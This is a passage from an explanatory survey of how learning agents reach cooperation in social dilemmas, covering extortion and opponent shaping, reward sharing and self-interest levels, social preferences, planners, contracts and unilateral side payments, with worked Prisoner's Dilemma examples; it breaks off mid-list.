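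| 1 (tit for tat) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 | None, since B loses |

In the first three rows, B's best reply is to cooperate fully, even though A gains far more. In the last row, B would do better to defect and earn 1. An extorter therefore has to let its partner earn more by cooperating than by defecting.

Extortion is not a dominant strategy, despite the title of Press and Dyson's paper. If two agents each return only 60% of the other's cooperation, cooperation dies out and each ends up earning 1 point per round. Either agent would earn 1.8 by always cooperating while the other kept its strategy.

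Press and Dyson distinguish partners that simply adjust their play towards higher payoffs from partners that understand the extorter might change its strategy. The second kind may refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs, in the hope of a better offer. People do not always refuse. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extorting programs earned more than generous ones when the games were long enough and the human players knew they faced a machine. More than half of the extorting programs ended up with an average payoff above that of mutual cooperation.

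### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain how attempts at extortion can produce fair cooperation. They study learning-aware agents, which play a long series of games against the same partner and remember all of them. Such an agent updates its policy only after the whole series, whereas an independent learner updates after each batch of games. The learning-aware agent can therefore observe how its behaviour affects the partner's learning, without access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. The account has three steps:

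1. Learning-aware agents learn to extort independent learners. They do so even if they start by always defecting, because extortion earns more than mutual defection.
2. Two extorters push each other towards cooperation. Each faces a partner that returns part of its cooperation, so each earns more by cooperating more.
3. A mixed population keeps both pressures going. Games against independent learners make constant defection unprofitable, and games against other learning-aware agents make extortion unprofitable.

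In the experiments, mixed populations learned to cooperate even when they started from constant defection, but populations made up only of learning-aware agents did not. When all agents were learning-aware, their partners no longer changed during a series of games, so the agents had no evidence that a different policy could have made their partners more cooperative.

The same account explains some of LOLA's behaviour. A LOLA agent simulates an independent learner that starts from the partner's current policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated partner stays similar to the real one, which is also trying to extort, so both pressures are present. If it looks many steps ahead, the simulated partner drifts away from the real one and only the pressure to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents earned little in that case. To check that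 the agents were extorting and not just defecting, they froze a policy trained with 20 steps of look-ahead and paired it with a new independent learner. The new learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

Neural-network agents reproduced these results, but only when the training method correctly weighted an agent's influence on its partner. An independent learner that trains on a large batch of games changes its policy only slightly in response to one action in one game, but that change affects every game in the next batch. Meulemans's method adds up these small effects. An earlier method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping, gave too much weight to the current game in this setting, and the whole group learned to defect.

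### Weis and colleagues: varied partners instead of special learners

The Meulemans experiments need two kinds of agent that learn at different speeds. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, replaced them with ordinary independent learners. Each agent was a sequence model, here a small recurrent network, that chose its next action from everything that had happened so far in the game. Each game was 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1.

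Each agent played half of its games against another learner. In the other half, its partner followed a fixed strategy with five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent could tell which kind of partner it had only from the partner's moves.

Weis's group used two training methods, a standard actor-critic method and one they call Predictive Policy Improvement. In the second, the network learns to predict the course of a game, and the agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead before each move. With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other in experiments with ten random starting points.

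The researchers then made two changes, separately:

- They told each agent who its partner was at the start of the game. For a fixed strategy, the agent received the exact probabilities of cooperating, while a learner was simply marked as such.
- They removed the fixed strategies, so that each agent trained only against another learner.

Both changes led to mutual defection.

This happens because agents without labels have to adapt during a game. The best reply depends on which fixed strategy an agent faces, so it must try some moves, watch the responses and adjust. Weis and colleagues call this learning in context, because it happens through the network's memory of the game while its parameters stay the same. An agent that adjusts like this can be extorted, just as an independent learner that updates between games can.

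Telling agents who their partners are removes the need for this adjustment. An agent can look up the right reply to a fixed strategy and keep a separate policy for partners marked as learners. That policy need not respond to the partner's moves. If it doesn't, the partner gains nothing by cooperating, and both learn to defect. Cooperation in the original experiment therefore depends on agents not knowing in advance whether a partner is fixed or learning.

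Practice with fixed strategies is therefore not enough by itself, because the agents that knew their partners' identities also had it. The effect of the second change is slightly harder to isolate for the agents that simulate ahead, because their initial training data also changed, from games between fixed strategies to random moves.

Weis's group also tested each link in the explanation:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify a strategy and reach the best reply within a single game.
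2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two of the resulting extorters against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then from one game to the next.

The third step was less reliable with the actor-critic method. In runs from five random starting points, the extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. This collapse did not occur in the combined training with varied partners.

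### Agents built to reciprocate

A designer can also build reciprocity into an agent rather than wait for it to emerge. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) does this for games in which cooperating takes many moves. The agent first learns two policies by playing against itself, a cooperative one that maximises the sum of both players' rewards and a defecting one that maximises only its own reward. When it then plays a partner, it starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much the partner gains by departing from cooperation. Once the total gain passes a threshold, the agent defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperating.

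Measuring the partner's gain is more robust than comparing its moves with a script, since many ways of playing may be equally cooperative. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, in an idealised version without estimation errors, cooperating is the partner's best reply if it would lose enough from permanent mutual defection compared with the most it could gain by departing from cooperation once. In the running example, this requires a discount factor above 1/3, the same as for grim trigger. The result assumes that the two players' cooperative policies are compatible and that the players agree on how to divide the gains.

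In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) developed an agent that learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy from its own rewards. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to an action, then estimates what that outcome would be worth to it in the partner's position. It multiplies this estimate by a weight α, then adds the result to its own expected reward for the cooperative policy and subtracts it for the defecting policy.

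In a single round of the running example, which uses the same payoffs as one of their tests, the cooperative policy values the actions as follows:

| Agent's action | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3α | 4α |
| Defect | 4 | 1 + α |

Cooperating is worth 3α − 1 more than defecting whatever the partner does, so it is the better choice if α is above 1/3. But this holds only for the agent's modified values. Defecting still earns more in the game itself, and a partner that maximizes only its own score can take advantage of the agent. When Morri and colleagues paired an agent that used only the cooperative policy with a standard learner, the agent earned 0.7 per round and the learner 3.7.

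Two standard learners earned a total of 2 per round. When one was replaced by an agent that switched to the defecting policy after being exploited, the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6. This held whether the switching agent had trained beforehand or learned both policies during play. The standard learner cooperated out of self-interest, because its partner made defection unprofitable.

Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of the river-cleaning game Clean Up in which agents can temporarily freeze each other. Two standard learners earned 14 in total, a standard learner and a switching agent earned 16, and a standard learner and an agent that always used the cooperative policy earned 18. The results varied enough between runs that the ranking is uncertain. Still, freezing a partner also stops it from cleaning, so the punisher gets fewer apples.

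### Other partners and larger games

None of these methods makes cooperation dominant, because the best reply still depends on the partner. Weis and colleagues trained agents that cooperated with other learners but often defected once they had identified a partner that followed a fixed strategy and did not reciprocate.

An agent's advantage in shaping also depends on adapting more slowly than its partner. An extorter holds its policy steady while its partner adjusts to it. If the owners of two agents both seek this advantage by preventing their agents from adapting, both agents may end up defecting, like the two extorters that each return 60% of the other's cooperation.

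Extortion is unfair to independent learners, but they may still earn more than they would with one another. In the LOLA experiments, an independent learner earned 1.46 against a LOLA agent and 1.01 against another independent learner. In CleanUp-Lite, the learning-aware agents of Meulemans's group left most of the cleaning to independent learners, but the independent learners earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the group's learning-aware agents first induced their partners to cooperate and then exploited them towards the end of the series, when the agents had little future cooperation left to lose.

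Most of the evidence comes from two-player games, but *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one method, Advantage Alignment, as suitable for more than two agents, even when they see only part of their surroundings. Each agent tracks whether recent events went better or worse for it than expected, and leans towards actions that benefit the others if they went better and actions that harm the others if they went worse. This amounts to a graded form of tit for tat, but it requires the agent to be able to estimate what benefits the others.

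Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a neural network to discover a learning rule. Once trained, the rule needs only the agent's own payoffs and its observations during play. They first trained it on a mixture of partners, with 40% of the weight on copies of itself, 40% on independent learners and 20% on partners that almost always took the same action. They then added agents trained to exploit it. The rule achieved the highest average score in a tournament covering four small repeated games and the Coin Game, and also ranked first when playing against itself. But when copies met during training, the researchers gave both the average of their payoffs, so the rule's success with copies is not evidence that self-interest alone leads to cooperation.

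Weis and colleagues suggest that their mechanism could work in large language models, which already learn from varied data and adapt to what they read. The networks they tested were far smaller and played only the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Language-model agents may also be able to tell what kind of partner they face from names, system descriptions or writing style. If so, they may lose the uncertainty that sustained cooperation in the experiment.

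## How much reward must agents share before cooperation becomes dominant?

Opponent shaping depends on how the partner learns, but agents can avoid this dependence by sharing their rewards. If an agent receives part of everything its partner earns, it gains from helping the partner, whatever the partner does. If the share is large enough, cooperation becomes a dominant strategy.

### Two agents

Suppose both agents in the running example make a binding agreement to keep a share *s* of their rewards and give the rest to each other. The agent then ends up with:

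| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 4(1 − *s*) |
| Agent defects | 4*s* | 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 3 > 4*s*, and against a defector if 4(1 − *s*) > 1. Both conditions reduce to *s* < 3/4. For example, if each agent keeps 70% of its reward, cooperating earns 3 instead of 2.8 against a cooperator and 1.2 instead of 1 against a defector. At exactly 3/4, the two actions tie.

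For any benefit *b* and cost *c*, an agent that defects saves *c* and keeps *sc* of it after sharing, while an agent that cooperates gives the other *b* and gets (1 − *s*)*b* back. Cooperation is therefore dominant if *s* is below *b*/(*b* + *c*), which Willis and colleagues call the self-interest level of the game. The higher this level, the less the agents need to share. Once both cooperate, sharing leaves their rewards unchanged, because each gives away 0.75 points and receives 0.75.

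Chicken and Stag Hunt both have a level of 2/3, so they need more sharing than the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each contains only one motive for defecting. When defecting is tempting in these games, it gains the agent 1 point and costs the partner only 2, so a cooperator gets less back through sharing than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Any number of agents

With *n* agents, each keeps *s* and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent *i* ends up with

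*r′*<sub>*i*</sub> = *s* *r*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards)

Suppose that, for some combination of the others' choices, defecting would gain the agent *G* and cost the others *L* in total. Cooperating is better if

*s* < *L*/(*L* + (*n* − 1)*G*)

The self-interest level is the smallest of these limits, over every agent and every combination of choices that makes defecting tempting.

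If each agent keeps only 1/*n* of its reward, everyone receives an equal share of the group's total. Under the definition used by Willis's group, cooperating raises that total whatever the others do, so it also raises the agent's own share. Cooperation is therefore always dominant at 1/*n*, and the self-interest level is at least 1/*n*.

### Paying the agents who matter

Agents that divide transfers equally give away more reward than necessary if they depend on some partners more than others. In the general version, each agent chooses a separate share for each partner, and a reward-transfer matrix records these shares with a row for each giver and a column for each receiver. The general self-interest level comes from the matrix that makes cooperation dominant while letting the agent that keeps the least keep as much as possible.

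Willis and colleagues find this matrix with a linear programme, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. It maximises a number *z* under three conditions:

- Every agent keeps at least *z* of its own reward.
- Every share lies between 0 and 1, and each agent's shares add up to 1.
- After transfers, no agent earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do.

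Two three-agent games show the effect of the extra freedom. In both, a defector gains 1 point and a cooperator gives away 3. In the symmetrical game, a cooperator gives 1.5 points to each of the other two agents. In the cyclical game, the agents are arranged in a ring, and a cooperator gives all 3 points to the next agent.

If the agents divide their transfers equally, each receives (1 − *s*)/2 of each partner's reward. A cooperator gets back 2 × 1.5 × (1 − *s*)/2 in the symmetrical game and 3 × (1 − *s*)/2 in the cyclical game. Both equal 1.5(1 − *s*), which exceeds *s* if *s* is below 3/5.

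In the cyclical game, agents can keep more of their own reward if they share the rest only with the agent whose cooperation benefits them. A cooperator then gets back 3(1 − *s*), and the limit on *s* rises to 3/4, the same as with two agents.

In the symmetrical game, redirecting the transfers doesn't help. The three agents give away a total of 3(1 − *s*) of a reward, and each whole reward transferred returns 1.5 to a cooperator, so the total return is 4.5(1 − *s*). For cooperation to be dominant for all three, they need a total return of 3*s*, so *s* cannot exceed 3/5 however they direct the payments.

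Most games are less regular. In one three-agent game with no pattern in its payoffs, agents can keep up to 36% of their reward if they divide their transfers equally and 49% with the best transfer matrix. The calculation soon becomes slow as the number of agents grows, because the third condition produces *n* × 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> inequalities, which is 12 for three agents and over a million for 17. A laptop took 86 seconds for 17 agents.

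A matrix can also lead agents to the highest total reward in some games the definition excludes. Suppose everyone in the symmetrical game loses 1 point if all three make the same choice. The total is then highest when exactly two cooperate. Equal transfers give all the agents the same incentives, so they cannot make defecting dominant for one agent and cooperating dominant for the other two. Willis and colleagues found a matrix that does, although the agents must first agree who will defect, and each keeps only 3/11 of its reward.

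How the level changes as groups grow also depends on the structure of the game. With the same benefit and cost, the level in the symmetrical game is 3/(*n* + 2) for *n* agents, which is 1/3 for seven agents and under 3% for a hundred. In the cyclical game, it stays at 3/4. If every agent in a ring affects all the others, but the effect halves with each step of distance, the level falls only to 3/7, because each agent needs to reward only its two neighbours. If one central agent interacts with all the others, the level falls towards zero, because that agent has to reward all of them.

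### Seven agents in Commons Harvest and Clean Up

Agents in a complex environment can cooperate to different degrees, and how much they cooperate can depend on how much reward they share. Suppose four agents have a dollar each and can pay into a fund, which they then split equally. The fund triples the first 50 cents of each agent's contribution but only doubles the rest. A contribution multiplied by *k* pays off for an agent if *s*, the share of its rewards that it keeps, is below *k*/4. Agents that keep 60% of their rewards therefore contribute 50 cents, and agents that keep less than half contribute the full dollar.

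Nobody can list every policy in Commons Harvest or Clean Up to apply the formula, so in 2025 Willis and colleagues estimated the level by gradually increasing reward sharing among seven selfishly trained agents. Their estimate is the largest share at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best total they measured. The table gives the average total over five random starting points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

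| Share each agent keeps | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

The estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. With seven agents, an agent must therefore value another agent's apple at about 33–40% of one of its own in Commons Harvest, and about 40–50% in Clean Up.

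The change in Commons Harvest is abrupt. Results varied widely between runs at 0.33, but all five runs had recovered at 0.29. The evidence for Clean Up is weaker. Willis and colleagues treated a total as worse than the best if the *p*-value, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance, was below 0.1. The *p*-value for Clean Up at 0.29 was 0.06, so the more usual threshold of 0.05 would have given the same estimate as for Commons Harvest.

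Sharing rewards changed the division of labour in Clean Up. In a recorded episode after training, one agent cleaned the river full time and ate no apples, living on its share of what the others harvested. In Commons Harvest, sharing removed the reason to overharvest, but the agents did not learn to coordinate. Under full pooling, all seven agents would have been better off if one had harvested alone while the other six waited in an empty corner.

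### Is cooperation dominant at these levels?

If agents that start out selfish learn to cooperate, that suggests cooperation is dominant but does not prove it. A second experiment shows how much the starting point matters. Willis and colleagues put agents that had learned the environment alone into groups of seven. These groups learned to cooperate at the estimated level and under full pooling. They also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, when agents kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level. Agents can therefore learn to cooperate at shares where a selfish group might not.

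This makes the selfish start a better test than a neutral one, but it is only one kind of start, with one learning algorithm. A more direct test would measure what cooperators and defectors earn after transfers, for each number of cooperating partners, but it would cover only the policies compared.

Cooperation can be dominant in each round taken alone but not in the game as a whole, because partners can respond to what an agent does, and some responses reward defection. Suppose two agents play the running example twice and each keeps 70% of its reward, which makes cooperation dominant in a single round. The partner cooperates in the first round, and cooperates in the second only if the agent defected in the first. Cooperating twice then earns the agent 3 + 1.2 = 4.2, while defecting first and then cooperating earns 2.8 + 3 = 5.8.

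Willis and colleagues argue by backward induction that a known, finite number of rounds leaves the self-interest level unchanged, but their argument does not apply to a partner like this one. Commons Harvest also has many steps, and cooperation there can be dominant only against a restricted set of partners.

### Requiring only an equilibrium

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines an earlier measure that requires cooperation only to be an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy. Each player's payoff is increased by α times the group's total, and the selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium. In the running example, each agent then gets 3 + 6α from mutual cooperation, while a lone defector gets 4 + 4α. These are equal at α = 1/2, which is the selfishness level.

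An agent with α = 1/2 gives its own reward three times the weight of its partner's, as does an agent that keeps 3/4 of its own reward and receives 1/4 of its partner's. The two measures agree because defecting gains the same amount whatever the partner does. They also agree in Chicken, where an agent gains by defecting only if its partner cooperates. They differ in Stag Hunt, where the selfishness level is zero because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but each agent must give away a third of its reward to make cooperation dominant.

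Willis and colleagues criticise the selfishness level for not explaining where the added reward comes from. But Apt and Schäfer show that a designer can scale the new payoffs down to the original total without changing the players' incentives. The bonus then only redistributes the original reward.

The measures can give opposite impressions of group size. The table uses the benefit and cost of the running example:

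| What a cooperator gives | Share each agent can keep | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in total, split among the others | Falls from 3/4 with two agents to 1/3 with seven | 1/2 at every size |
| 3 to each of the others | 3/4 at every size | Falls from 1/2 with two agents to 1/17 with seven |

For cooperation to be dominant in the first game, an agent must value each other agent's reward a third as much as its own, regardless of how many others there are. With six others instead of one, it gives away more of its reward in total and keeps a smaller share.

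Apt and Schäfer also prove that the selfishness level of one model of the commons is infinite. Each agent takes a fraction of a resource and earns that fraction multiplied by the fraction nobody takes. The agents' total payoff is highest when they together take half the resource. If two agents take a quarter each and one of them then takes 0.01 more, it gains 0.0024 while the group loses only 0.0001. The ratio of private gain to group loss grows without limit as the excess shrinks, so no finite α deters every excess.

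The infinite level makes the shortfall seem larger than it is. With two agents, purely selfish play reaches 89% of the best total, and play with α = 1 reaches 98%. The level is infinite only because the definition requires the exact optimum. The estimate for Commons Harvest could be finite because its statistical test does not count small shortfalls.

### Agents that care about others

A designer can also train an agent on a score that includes the other agents' rewards, without transferring any reward between agents. In the running example, cooperation is dominant under this score if the agent adds more than a third of its partner's reward to its own. This is the same threshold as for the cooperative policy of Morri and colleagues.

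A concern for fairness works differently. Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of inequity aversion by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which an agent loses utility both when others have more than it does and when they have less. With two agents, the score is

own reward − *e* × (amount by which the agent is behind) − *g* × (amount by which it is ahead)

The weights *e* and *g* are often called envy and guilt. In the running example, an agent that exploits a cooperator scores 4 − 4*g*, so it prefers to cooperate if *g* is above 1/4. Against a defector, it scores −4*e* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it always defects. Enough guilt removes the greed motive and in effect turns the game into a Stag Hunt, but no choice of weights makes cooperation dominant, because fear remains and envy adds to it.

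The 2018 experiments by Hughes and colleagues fit this analysis. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents solved the problem, with two of them regularly cleaning the river, but the method worked only when all five were guilty. The paper acknowledges that "our guilty agents are quite exploitable".

Envy helped in Harvest, where agents could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. One envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined those who took too much. The fines reduced what the others earned from overharvesting, but they also destroyed a large part of the group's reward. Both feelings helped only when agents had them at the time of the offence. They seem to have worked partly as an early warning of damage that would otherwise have appeared much later.

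*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) retested such preferences with a newer learning algorithm. In Commons Harvest, seven inequity-averse agents that could see one another's rewards earned a total of −1,935, because they fined one another or almost stopped harvesting. In Clean Up, the most productive group was five benevolent agents, which valued the others' average reward as well as their own. They earned 1,530 in total, but two of them did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

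Agents often can't realistically see each other's rewards, so Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn to predict its own reward, then use the same predictor to estimate others' rewards from what it saw them do. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that used these estimates and a forecast of future rewards divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Their total was about 12% below the benevolent group's. But when agents could see only part of the map, the forecast was wrong about who was ahead, and cooperation collapsed.

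Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for a partner with concern for equality. For two agents, the score is

[ *w* × (own reward)<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *w*) × (partner's reward)<sup>ρ</sup> ]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

At ρ = 1 this is a weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalise unequal rewards. In Cleanup they set *w* to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2, so an agent cared more about its partner's reward than about its own. The running example shows what each part does:

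| Agent's score with *w* = 0.3 | Cooperates with a cooperator | Defects on a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector | Defects on a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism only (ρ = 1) | 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Altruism and fairness (ρ = 0.2) | 3 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 1 |

Altruism alone makes cooperation dominant in the agent's own score. Adding fairness gives the agent more reason to cooperate with a cooperator, but makes defecting the better reply to a defector.

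Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts fail. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents. The gap was smaller in the ordinary version (six runs against three), and the comparison in Harvest used only one random starting point. In separate tests, more altruism increased the total amount of cleaning, while more fairness spread the work more evenly without increasing the total.

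Pairs trained on their average reward never cleaned together. One agent cleaned while the other harvested, and these pairs earned about 40% less than the pairs with both concerns. Neither agent had any incentive to shirk under full pooling, so they must have failed to learn the better joint behaviour.

### Why would a selfish owner want such an agent?

Willis and colleagues object that a self-interested party may have no reason to adopt these preferences, since they make an agent pursue something other than its own reward. If each owner in the running example can field either a selfish agent or one that always cooperates out of concern for its partner, the owners face the Prisoner's Dilemma themselves. This objection doesn't apply if one owner runs all the agents. Separate owners might worry, though, because one agent in the benevolent Clean Up group earned no reward even though every agent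 had the same concern for others.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, found that making a single agent care about its partners' rewards can raise that agent's own long-run payoff in a Stag Hunt. In the Stag Hunt used earlier, an agent that values its partner's reward more than half as much as its own will hunt the stag whatever the partner does. A selfish partner that keeps meeting it learns to hunt the stag too, and both earn 4 instead of 1. The same agent would do badly in Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish partner's best reply to a reliable cooperator is to defect.

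A real transfer is different from private concern because it changes the partner's incentives. Suppose an owner in the running example commits to giving away 34% of its agent's reward. The partner now gets back 0.34 × 3 = 1.02 for cooperating, slightly more than the 1 point it gives up, so cooperation becomes dominant for the partner. If each owner can commit to giving either 34% or nothing, and each agent then plays its dominant action, an owner's agent earns:

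| | Other owner gives nothing | Other owner gives 34% |
|---|---|---|
| Owner gives nothing | 1 | 1.36 |
| Owner gives 34% | 2.64 | 3 |

Giving is better in both columns, so a purely selfish owner should commit to it. However, it is not dominant over every possible share, because giving 23% earns 3.33 against an owner who gives 34%. If only one owner commits, its agent still defects while the partner cooperates, so full cooperation requires both owners to share.

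Committing to share rewards is less attractive in Chicken. An owner who expects the other agent to cooperate anyway can earn 4 by defecting, but only 3 under an agreement that makes both cooperate. Willis and colleagues conclude that in partial dilemmas, whether an agent should agree to share depends on what it expects its partner to do.

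## Which payments, contracts and mediators make cooperation dominant?

An agent that shares a fixed proportion of its reward pays its partners whether or not they cooperate. If someone can observe who cooperates, payments can depend on cooperation, and sometimes the promise of a payment is enough. The promise can come from an outsider or from the agents to each other. The agents can also let a third party act for them.

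### Payments from an outsider

Suppose an outsider promises each agent in the running example 1.1 points for cooperating. The agent then earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

Cooperating is better by 0.1 in both columns, so it is dominant. Both agents cooperate, and the outsider pays 2.2. Any promise above 1 works, so the outsider can bring the total cost as close to 2 as it likes.

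Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, give a formula for the lowest cost of making an outcome dominant. It adds up the most that each agent could gain by departing from the outcome alone:

*k*(*z*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max [ *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*<sub>−*i*</sub>) − *u*<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*<sub>−*i*</sub>) ]

Here *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is agent *i*'s part in the desired outcome, *z*<sub>−*i*</sub> is everyone else's, and the maximum is over agent *i*'s possible actions *x*<sub>*i*</sub>. In the running example, each agent could gain 4 − 3 = 1 by defecting, so the total cost is 2. Paying exactly 2 makes cooperation weakly dominant. The outsider pays each agent 1 for cooperating with a cooperator, which makes cooperating and defecting equally good, and promises slightly more than 1 for cooperating with a defector. The second promise costs nothing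 because neither agent defects.

In Stag Hunt, an outsider can make cooperation dominant by promising a payment it never has to make. If it promises 1.1 to an agent that hunts the stag alone, hunting the stag earns 4 rather than 3 when the partner also hunts it, and 1.1 rather than 1 when the partner doesn't. Both agents therefore hunt the stag, and neither is owed the payment. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that an outsider can bring about an outcome in this way without paying anything exactly when the outcome is already an equilibrium.

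Such promises cost the outsider a little when the agents are learning. If both agents prefer the stag but each picks at random in 10% of rounds, exactly one of them leaves the stag in 9.5% of rounds, and the outsider pays about 0.1 points per round on average.

The formula assumes that the outsider can observe the agents' actions, that they trust it to pay, and that it cannot fine them. With fines, making cooperation dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma would cost the outsider nothing either, because a fine of more than 1 for defecting is enough and nobody who cooperates has to pay it.

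### A planner that learns what to pay

An outsider may not know the payoffs well enough to choose the right payments. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, developed an early method for learning them. Their planner observes both agents' actions and can give or take up to 3 points from each. It seeks to maximise the agents' total reward, but its payments affect that total only by changing what the agents learn. Like a LOLA agent, it therefore looks one learning step ahead. It changes its payment rule θ<sub>*p*</sub> in proportion to

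Σ<sub>*i*</sub> η<sub>*i*</sub> × ∂²*P*<sub>*i*</sub>/∂θ<sub>*p*</sub>∂θ<sub>*i*</sub> × ∂*V*/∂θ<sub>*i*</sub>

*P*<sub>*i*</sub> is what agent *i* expects to receive from the planner, θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the agent's policy, η<sub>*i*</sub> is its learning rate and *V* is the agents' total reward. The second derivative measures how a change in the payments would redirect the agent's learning. The last term shows whether total reward rises when the agent's policy moves that way.

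Baumann's group tested the planner on the running example, with agents that initially cooperated a quarter of the time. After 4,000 rounds, the probability of mutual cooperation was 98.7% with the planner and 0.004% without it. The planner first rewarded cooperation. Once cooperation was common, rewarding it became expensive, so the planner switched to punishing the rare defections. By then its payments had removed both greed and fear, so cooperation was dominant in the modified game.

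When the researchers switched the planner off for another 4,000 rounds, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48%. In a Stag Hunt it stayed at 99.6%, because cooperation there is an equilibrium even without payments.

The planner was less effective with fewer powers or less information. When it could only transfer points between the agents, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached 91.4%. When it had to estimate the agents' expected rewards from the rounds they played, cooperation reached 61.3%, and the average payments were about four times as large.

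A designer who controls the training can replace the agents' rewards. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, ranked 500 runs of an apple-harvesting game by how well the group withstood disruptions. They inferred a reward function that gives higher totals to the better runs. Two agents trained on a mixture of this function and their own harvest ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes. In a larger version with four agents, this happened in 6 of 50 episodes, versus 25 of 50 for agents trained on their harvest alone. Like the results for agents trained to care about others, these results don't show that cooperating gives an agent a higher original reward.

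### A contract between the agents

Agents can do without an outsider's money if they sign a contract. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, define a contract as a set of payments between agents that depend on what they do and add up to zero. One of their examples requires a defector to pay the other agent 1.5 points. In the running example, an agent that has signed this contract earns:

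| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 1.5 |
| Agent defects | 2.5 | 1 |

If both agents defect, their payments to each other cancel out. Any fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant, and since both agents then cooperate, neither has to pay. Any fine above 1 also makes cooperation dominant in the Chicken and Stag Hunt games used earlier, although those games require more reward sharing than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

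The contract works only if something forces a defector to pay. Without enforcement, an agent that has just exploited its partner does better by keeping its 4 points than by handing over 1.5 of them. Christoffersen and colleagues build the payments into the rewards, so an agent cannot break a contract. In practice, enforcement may be unreliable. If it succeeds only half the time, the fine must exceed 2, because agents respond to the expected payment. If the enforcer mistakes one action for the other 10% of the time, defecting raises the chance of a fine by only 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%, so the fine must exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25.

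Contracts also require a reward that agents can transfer. Tewolde and colleagues point out that such a transfer is often impossible, for example when one agent values an item for sentimental reasons and the other would get much less from it.

### Why promises without a signature fall short

An agent can make a binding promise to pay without anyone's agreement, but such a promise may not lead both agents to cooperate. Suppose that in the running example only agent A promises to pay, and offers B 1.1 points for cooperating. As with one-sided reward sharing, B then cooperates while A still defects. A earns 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 and B earns 1.1. Both gain compared with mutual defection, but A gets 1.9 of the 2 extra points, and the total is 4 instead of the 6 they would earn if both cooperated.

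If both promise 1.2, cooperation is dominant for both and each earns 3. But A can cut its promise to 1.1. B still cooperates, and A earns 3 + 1.2 − 1.1 = 3.1. Both agents have a reason to keep lowering their promises until they reach 1, where cooperating and defecting give the same payoff.

According to Tewolde and colleagues, Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that side payments which agents can promise unilaterally will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The running example is a borderline case, because promises of exactly 1 leave the agents indifferent and they might still cooperate. The failure is clearer if a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4. Agent A can then make two promises:

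- It will pay B a ruinous sum if A itself cooperates. This commits A to defecting.
- It will pay B 1.1 if B cooperates while A defects. B accepts the role of lone cooperator because 1.1 is more than the 1 point from mutual defection.

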